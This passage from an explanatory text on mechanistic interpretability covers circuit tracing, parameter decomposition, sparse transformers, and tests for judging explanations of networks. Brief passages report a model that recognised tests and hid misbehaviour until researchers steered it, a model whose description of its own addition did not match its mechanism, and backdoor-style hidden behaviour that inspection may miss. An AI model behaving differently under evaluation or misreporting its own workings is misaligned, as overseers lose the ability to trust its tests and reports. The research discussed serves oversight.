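One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

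The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model can't skip this step, because of how a single feature works. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a number that depends on the first digit plus a number that depends on the second. So, for any such feature,

value(1, 4) + value(2, 3) = value(1, 3) + value(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one value on the right must be positive too. A feature meant to detect sums of 5 would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs features for particular pairs of digits first, and can combine them into "ends in 5" afterwards.

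To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in turn and watched the rest. Reversing the last-digit features suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the size features did the opposite. That is good evidence for two largely separate paths. The answers themselves fitted less neatly:

| Features reversed | Answer that the graph suggests | Model's answer |
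|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98, as if both numbers ended in 9 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 92, as if both numbers ended in 6 | 91 |

Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the 98. Reversing a feature also pushes the model further from its normal state than removing it would, and these experiments kept the attention patterns fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The part about 6 and 9 is roughly right, but where the reply describes a carry, the graph contains an estimate of the sum's approximate size. The error nodes could in principle hide a carry as well. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and learned to do addition by a separate process. This case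 is the reason for the earlier advice to treat a model's explanation of its own code as a hypothesis.

The same "6 plus 9" feature turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998. An analyst who had studied the feature only in sums would have labelled it correctly but missed much of what the model uses it for.

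Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* has since applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an older open model.

### Splitting the weights instead

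Transcoder features aren't in the original model. They are replacements that behave similarly, so an explanation in terms of them may not describe what the model's own weights do. *Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights themselves. Here is a table of four weights, split in two different ways:

```
3  1     2  2      1 -1
1  3  =  2  2  +  -1  1

3  1     3  1      0  0
1  3  =  0  0  +   1  3
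```

In the first split, one part responds only to the sum of the two inputs and the other only to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the difference is zero, so the second part does nothing and the analyst could delete it for that input. The other split is also arithmetically correct, but the network needs both of its parts when the inputs are 1 and 1, or 1 and −1. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the first, in which the parts add up to the original weights but the network needs only a few of them for each input.

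Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Most of the lead researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Like the parts in the first split, each part reads one direction and writes one direction. A helper network estimates how much each part matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then shrinks the parts rated unimportant, both at random and in the combinations that do the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output.

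The damaging combinations matter because two parts may cancel each other out, so that deleting either one alone would change the output but deleting both would not. A method that only tried deleting all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could overlook both.

The method found about 10,000 parts in use across the model, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

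| Parts in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small difference in loss corresponds to most of the training, because a model improves very slowly towards the end. By the same measure, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when its output replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4, though the two models are hardly comparable.

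The decomposition still fails when researchers deliberately search for damaging combinations of parts. After 20 steps of search, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. So some of the parts that the method classifies as unimportant matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition doesn't need to survive every such attack, but they describe theirs as "clearly not at all robust" at that level.

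They also report that their parts reproduce the model better than transcoder features do when the same number are active. That advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, although their method performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained for. A clearer advantage is that parameter decomposition covers attention, which attribution graphs take as given. For instance, one pair of parts in an attention layer detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited by hand some of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they expected.

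*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is about 120 times larger. It addresses the problem of competing splits by tying each part of the weights to activation features that it reads or writes. Its main example is a well-known circuit that other researchers had already found in a smaller model, so it is a useful check on the method but not yet a discovery.

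### Training a network to be readable

A software team that can't read its code can use a better decompiler or require readable code from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the second approach with neural networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

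For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed neurons and other small parts from the models until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary *dense* model that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit but kept the rest of the model, performance on the task got much worse, so the model depended on that circuit.

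One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a programmer could write down its whole mechanism in a few lines. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next.

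Researchers studying a circuit for closing lists of lists predicted that the model would sometimes write too few closing brackets in longer text. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, much as the bracket network in the previous section did, but it has no start marker to correct for the length of the text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens.

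Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error, making the model treat a flat list as nested. A successful prediction about untested inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a tidy diagram, and this one also held for dense models of similar ability, which failed on long lists too, although the researchers hadn't analyzed their internals.

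Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so an analyst might have traced it without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without that knowledge. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour would not know the task in advance.

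Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Making the weights of a fixed-size model sparser makes its circuits smaller but reduces its ability. Increasing the model's size while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes its circuits smaller and improves its ability, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

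Researchers have tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to look like the signal for a single one, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The evidence so far is two small examples, but if bridges worked on larger models, a company could keep its efficient model and still have a readable version of some of its behaviour.

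*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to individual weights. It tests OpenAI's sparse model for code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary small language model. Most of a sparse model's weights are zero and need no explanation. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense models.

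### Is complete reverse engineering a sensible goal?

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse weights, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post from the end of 2025. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each experiment gives a little information but the resulting picture can be misleading, whereas a programmer who opens a debugger may see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also thinks a real understanding of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to future systems. He points to progress since 2022, when the circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen whole attention heads. OpenAI's sparse circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts.

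His next target is to fully understand a model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, which could then help with understanding the next larger model. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, and that complete understanding may be impossible.

Neel Nanda, whose group found the addition circle, reached a different conclusion at Google DeepMind. His team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from late 2025, announces that it has stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team says it is disappointed with the progress of such work, its own included. It gives several reasons:

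- The reconstruction errors of methods like sparse autoencoders show no sign of going away.
- When an analyst removes one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Researchers call this *self-repair*.
- Modern systems work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, so much of what they do happens over many steps.

The team now chooses a practical task first and tries the simplest method that might work. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had become good at recognising tests. Researchers calculated a single direction from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

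DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several. Wiblin was blunter when introducing an interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, describing the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

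Some critics think the goal was a mistake from the start. A long-standing sceptic, commenting under DeepMind's post, calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and links to a 2025 article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. A commenter on Gao's post argues that a language model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts doesn't solve this, the commenter says, because being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes it. If the goal is only a fairly reliable answer, self-repair gets in the way, and the commenter sees little difference left between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants the ambitious research to continue.

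This is a strong argument against certainty, but a weaker one against understanding. People can understand something too big to hold in mind, such as Olah's operating system, if it comes in separate pieces. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a language model comes in separate pieces too. The "6 plus 9" feature is some evidence that it has reusable parts, but the feature also appears in journal citations, which shows that one part can be used in very different contexts.

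The pragmatic approach also has critics. Another comment under DeepMind's post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post from 2026, argues that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Others dispute the pessimism about interpretability. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving later model designs. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* says people can build leading systems that are understandable, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that being true.

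Both camps expect to hand some of the work to AI agents. DeepMind's post already counts investigations that agents can carry out as one of the field's successes. Gao and colleagues think circuits for complicated behaviour will be too large for people to read unaided, and that agents will need simpler parts to work with, which sparse models could supply. In the clearest result from 2026 so far, two models turned the Breakout network back into Python, but that network was small and designed rather than trained. For language models, *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that some autoencoder features have no clear meaning and that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what it computes.

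Using agents would also change what counts as success. The commenter who replied to Gao said that humans fully understand a model when a person can answer any question about it without simply passing the question to another system. An agent that could answer every question would be very useful to a reviewer, but nobody would understand the model by that definition.

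## Judging an explanation when there is no specification

An explanation of a network needs checking, whether it comes from a person or an AI agent. The reviewer can compare it with the network itself, just as they would compare an explanation of a binary with the binary. But matching outputs are weak evidence that the explanation describes the right mechanism, and a trained network has no source code that could confirm it.

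Researchers use several tests instead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small works out who receives something in a sentence, uses three of them to judge circuits:

- *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the network itself computes. For a circuit, the usual measure is whether it still gives the network's outputs when the researchers remove everything else.
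- *Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything the network uses for the task. The researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, and check that both get worse by the same amount.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every part, there should be some situation in which removing it matters.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, both detect cats, and the network answers "cat" if either is active. A circuit with only A is faithful, because it recognises every cat. It is incomplete, because if A is removed, the whole network still recognises cats through B, but the circuit doesn't. In a circuit with both neurons, removing B alone changes nothing, so an analyst might discard it. But if A has already been removed, removing B stops the circuit from recognising cats, so B belongs in the circuit.

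An explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs that nobody used to find it. Gao and colleagues predicted from their explanation of the bracket circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and it did.

### What to put in place of a removed part

A researcher can't simply take a neuron out, because later layers expect a number from it. The replacement might be zero, the neuron's average value, or its value on some other input. Suppose a network answers "yes" when A + B − 4.5 is positive, and these four inputs are equally common:

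| Input | A | B | A + B − 4.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −3.5 | No |

Someone proposes a circuit that consists of A alone. To test it, the researcher replaces B and counts how often the answer stays the same.

| Replacement for B | New values for inputs 1 to 4 | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.5, −1.5, −4.5, −4.5 | 50% |
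| The average, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 100% |
| B from a random input | Depends on the input drawn | 75% |

In the last row, inputs 1 and 2 change to "no" if they receive the 1 from input 4, and inputs 3 and 4 change to "yes" if they receive the 5 from input 2. Each of these changes has a one in four chance of happening.

So the same circuit can look useless, perfect or fairly good, depending on the replacement value. Zero is a harsh choice because B is never 0 in normal use. The average hides B's tendency to be higher when the answer is "yes". Random values are ones that B does take in normal use, but they create combinations that never occur, such as A = 3 with B = 1. A circuit's score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement.

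### A processor under the neuroscientist's microscope

One way to test a method is to apply it to a system that experts already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I. People designed the chip, so how it works is known. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

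"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and checked which of three games still started. Some transistors were essential to one game but not to the other two. Each transistor does a tiny step, such as part of an addition, that any program might need, and the games need different steps. It would therefore be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the usual reasoning about brain injuries would suggest.

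The experiment was sound and each result was true, but naming a transistor after the one task studied would be a mistake. Jonas and Kording could measure every transistor at every moment, but this complete access didn't solve the problem. Researchers have the same access to neural networks and run the same risk of naming a part too narrowly. The "6 plus 9" feature, for example, also helped to predict the year of a journal volume.

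### Casper's secret rule

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper set a challenge that has a known answer and is better suited to neural networks. He trained a small network to sort pictures of handwritten digits into two groups by a secret rule. Solvers received the network and the pictures but not the labels. He told them that the rule was simple and that the network followed it on 95.58% of the test pictures, and he gave them one picture of a 1 as a clue.

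Two solvers started with a layer of 200 neurons near the output. When they plotted its activations in two dimensions, the pictures formed a V. Pictures near the corner belonged to one group, and those along either arm belonged to the other. The neurons behind one arm responded to the shape of a 1, and those behind the other responded to its negative, with light and dark swapped. The solvers concluded, and Casper confirmed, that the rule put a picture in one group if it strongly resembled the clue or its negative, and in the other group if it didn't.

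The solvers also ran into the replacement problem. They set the neurons that detect the negative to zero, expecting to switch them off, but the network then put almost every picture in the same group. The neurons' resting level was below zero, so setting them to zero had partly switched them on. When the solvers used each neuron's lowest value instead, the results fitted their explanation. Switching off the detectors this way reduced the network to guessing on pictures that resembled the negative, but barely affected pictures that resembled the 1.

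Their most demanding test was *causal scrubbing*, a method from the research group Redwood Research. If an explanation is right, some inputs should be interchangeable as far as a given neuron is concerned. The tester swaps activations between those inputs, throughout the network, and checks whether the output survives. The solvers had sorted the 200 neurons into three groups, which allowed these swaps:

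| Supposed role | Number of neurons | Replacement activation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the 1 | 48 | From a picture that resembles the 1 about equally, or, if the neuron should be inactive, from any other picture where it should be inactive |
| Detects the negative | 31 | The same, for the negative |
| Does nothing | 121 | From any picture |

With all the swaps made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. This strongly supports the explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for the other 6% to 7%.

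A causal scrubbing score also depends on how much swapping the explanation allows. A vague explanation, under which every detail of every picture might matter to every neuron, allows no swaps and so scores 100%. The solvers' score is impressive because they let 121 neurons take a value from any picture.

### Errors that build up between steps

An explanation with several steps needs more than one kind of check. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, the first version of the 2-SAT study, complain that researchers have no agreed standard for judging such claims. They match each step of the explanation to a part of the network and propose four tests:

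| | Give one step the network's own values | Run all the steps so far from the original input |
|---|---|---|
| Compare intermediate results | Does this step do what its part of the network does? | Are the results still right by this point? |
| Put the result back into the network | Does the final output stay the same? | Does the final output stay the same? |

For the 2-SAT network, the steps are the parser and the brute-force evaluator. The left column tests the evaluator on clauses that the network parsed. The right column tests it on clauses from the explanation's parser, including that parser's mistakes.

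The difference matters because small errors can add up. If ten steps are each right on 99% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for addition on a circle covers only the left column.

These tests don't require labelled data, because the network supplies the comparison. The reviewer runs a sample of inputs and counts the failures. But a sample will probably miss a behaviour that only one input in a billion triggers, and the reviewer needs a proof to rule that out.

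### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of networks to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all its inputs. Their networks are small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. If each input is K numbers with 64 possible values each, it takes 16,777,216 runs when K is 4 and about 281 trillion when K is 8.

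An explanation can make the proof much shorter. Suppose a network works by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. In an invented version, each number n has a strength s(n), and its share of the attention is e<sup>s(n)</sup> divided by the total for all four numbers. It then adds ten times its share to the score for the answer n. The reviewer compares each strength with the next and finds that s rises by at least 2 every time. Any smaller number therefore has at most e<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.135, times the weight of the largest. The worst case is three numbers just below the largest, which still leaves the largest with a share of at least

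1 / (1 + 3 × 0.135) = 0.71

The right answer then scores at least 7.1 and every wrong answer scores at most 2.9, so the network is right on all 16,777,216 inputs. The proof took 63 comparisons and a little arithmetic.

Now suppose that s rises by only 0.2 between 40 and 41. The network will get 40, 40, 40, 41 wrong, because the three 40s together outweigh the 41, but it will still get 3, 7, 9, 41 right. A short proof can't distinguish these cases, so it counts all 285,935 inputs whose largest number is 41 as wrong and guarantees an accuracy of 98.3%. A longer proof that also counts the 40s would guarantee a higher accuracy.

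There is thus a trade-off between the length of the proof and the tightness of its *bound*, the accuracy it guarantees. Researchers measure the length by the amount of arithmetic needed to check it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a checking program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case accuracy. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one or a proof that takes too long to check.

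Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 random starts, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The trade-off between proof length and tightness can therefore be used to score explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to compare explanations of another kind of network, and argues that earlier explanations did not fully account for what those networks do.

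The method has trouble with noise, which Gross and colleagues call a key challenge. Suppose a network has 100 small leftover effects that follow no pattern, each able to change a score by 0.1 in either direction. They will mostly cancel, and typically add up to about 1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all go in the same direction and add up to 10. In the invented network, that would be more than twice the gap of 4.2 between right and wrong answers.

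Larger networks have more leftover effects, and researchers have so far written the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck. That paper tries to derive the proofs from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The research group ARC has shared a draft that estimates the accuracy of the same kind of network without trying to prove it. Both approaches require someone to define the right answer first. "The largest of K numbers" is an adequate definition, but nobody has one for most of what a chatbot does.

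### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

The tests so far check whether a given explanation is good enough, but not whether a completely different one would also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with a network so small that they could try almost every possibility. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

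There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. Two of them are

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then found an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, or 45,543 in total.

It's easy to see how a single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its activation is the sum of the inputs:

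| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron computes OR if every value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. An interpretation of a neuron was kept only if it was consistent with the interpretations of the neurons that feed into that neuron, but a great many interpretations met this condition.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the same effect as changing an algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

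Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one reading. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four operations.

XOR is an extreme case because an explanation has to account for only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. The circuit search also tested only outputs. A completeness test would probably have rejected many of the 85 circuits, since most of them leave out parts that the network uses. But the 159 matches had already passed a test based on interventions, and in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

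### Matching any algorithm to any network

The 159 matches all involved particular neurons. Networks spread information over many neurons, so most researchers also allow matches to combinations of neurons. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, in which certain entries are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables.

The text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for predicting this word has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researcher also runs the network on a text in which the first person named is the giver, copies the supposed variable from that run into the original one, and translates the list back into activations. The test counts as a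 success if the network now answers "Kristi".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network that meets some mild conditions. The network must solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm, each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and each layer must be able to lead to every possible output.

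The reason is that the map can identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and then pick whatever activations make the later layers give the required answer.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the giver algorithm on untrained models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had random weights and couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough map, the interventions still succeeded 100% of the time. The maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task.

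The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. On a different task, the researchers tried an algorithm that only copies the first input, and their maps did no better than about 50%. But a method that finds an algorithm in a network of random numbers needs further restriction.

### Narrowing the choice

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the list of activations but not calculate anything complicated. The theorem doesn't cover linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, these maps scored close to perfect only after the model was fully trained, and their scores rose along with the model's own ability.

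*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can connect two things that the model keeps separate. The paper uses an absurd rule, that the verb should be plural if the subject is a woman. No competent model follows this rule, and a model correctly continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing in the later layers uses it. Another, n, makes the verb plural if it is positive. For "The man next to the counter", both are −1. Now let the map be

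u = g

v = n − 2g

so u = −1 and v = 1. The researcher copies u = 1 from the sentence about the woman, leaves v alone and translates back. This gives g = 1 and n = v + 2u = 3, so the model continues with "are". The intervention appears to show that gender controls the verb, but the connection comes entirely from the −2g in the map.

Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind for a real model. They then turned to a more plausible case, the carried 1 when Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that such a model might use a carry. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they could remove the supposed carry from 27 + 64 and change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two directions that the map relied on, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random directions left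 it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13. The directions may do a little, then, but the model hardly needs them to add. (Other parts might have compensated for the loss, as the researchers acknowledge.)

To spot the problem, they also suggest comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the one that changes the output. The two are the same for a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, but they were at right angles in both of their false cases.

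Another restriction is that the match must hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on names it had not been trained on. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes success on new inputs the main requirement. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that someone can map onto it. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, and that a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. It cites work in which linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

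A third possibility is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible is good enough. This works less well for an auditor who wants to know whether a network contains a particular mechanism, because passing explanations may differ on whether it is there. The auditor then has to find an input or an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, just as Yona looks for inputs that distinguish between his guesses about a binary.

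Of the three, I would put most weight on new inputs, since a contrived map can satisfy a restriction on its form.

### When a mechanism counts as a bug

Even a unique and accurate explanation would not show whether the network is working properly. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 and gets every pair right except 100 + 50, for which it answers 40 instead of 37. One reviewer could report that the network adds, with one mistake. Another could report that it correctly computes "the sum, except that 100 + 50 gives 40". The second description is more accurate, but under it the network makes no mistake.

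*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* concludes that, in general, to say a network gets something wrong inside, a reviewer has to prefer a slightly inaccurate account of it to an exact one. This preference may be justified because the inaccurate account is simpler, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and corrects it. With the adder, it is justified because the researchers asked for sums. If somebody had planted the 40 as a secret signal, the network would be doing exactly what that person intended.

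For most trained networks, the nearest thing to a specification is the training objective, and a reviewer can show that a network falls short of it. Anyone who had Casper's rule could count the test pictures on which his network broke it, about 4.4%. The solvers didn't have the rule. Their own version disagreed with the network on 3.8% of the pictures, and until Casper confirmed the rule, only he could tell how much of that disagreement came from the network's errors rather than their own.

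The objective is also a poor guide to what people want. A language model is trained to predict text, misspellings included, so it does well on its objective when it reproduces a common misspelling. An objective usually doesn't specify a method either. The 2-SAT network is right on 99.76% of test formulas, and its brute-force method would be a bug only if someone had required the network to handle far more variables.

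### Tracing parts to requirements

In aviation, reviewers can check software against requirements written before the code. Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). They start from what the system must do and break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from. They then link every piece of source code to a requirement, and every requirement to tests. The links run both ways, so a reviewer can start from a line of code and find out why it is there. If no requirement explains it, the developers have to remove it or justify it. For the most critical software, they also have to check any machine code added by the compiler that doesn't correspond to the source.

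Astra's Breakout network could pass a rough version of this review, because each of its six working neurons has a stated purpose. A trained network can't, because its individual weights don't come from requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore takes a different approach, which it calls *learning assurance*, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

| | Conventional software under DO-178C | Learned component under EASA's guidance |
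|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the software must do, down to the level of code | What the component must do, the conditions it will operate in, and the data it needs |
| Traceability | From requirements to individual pieces of code | From requirements to the data and the trained model as a whole |
| Looking for unintended behaviour | Run tests based on the requirements and find the code they never reach | Test on separate data, and check that small changes to the input don't upset the output |

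The search for unreached code has no useful equivalent for a simple network, because every input runs through every layer. EASA's approach replaces it with evidence about the data and training process and statistical evidence about performance. This evidence can support a claim that the component works in the conditions its developers described, but it can't show that the component does nothing else, which is the purpose of linking code to requirements.

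Better inspection tools will not close that gap completely, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect.
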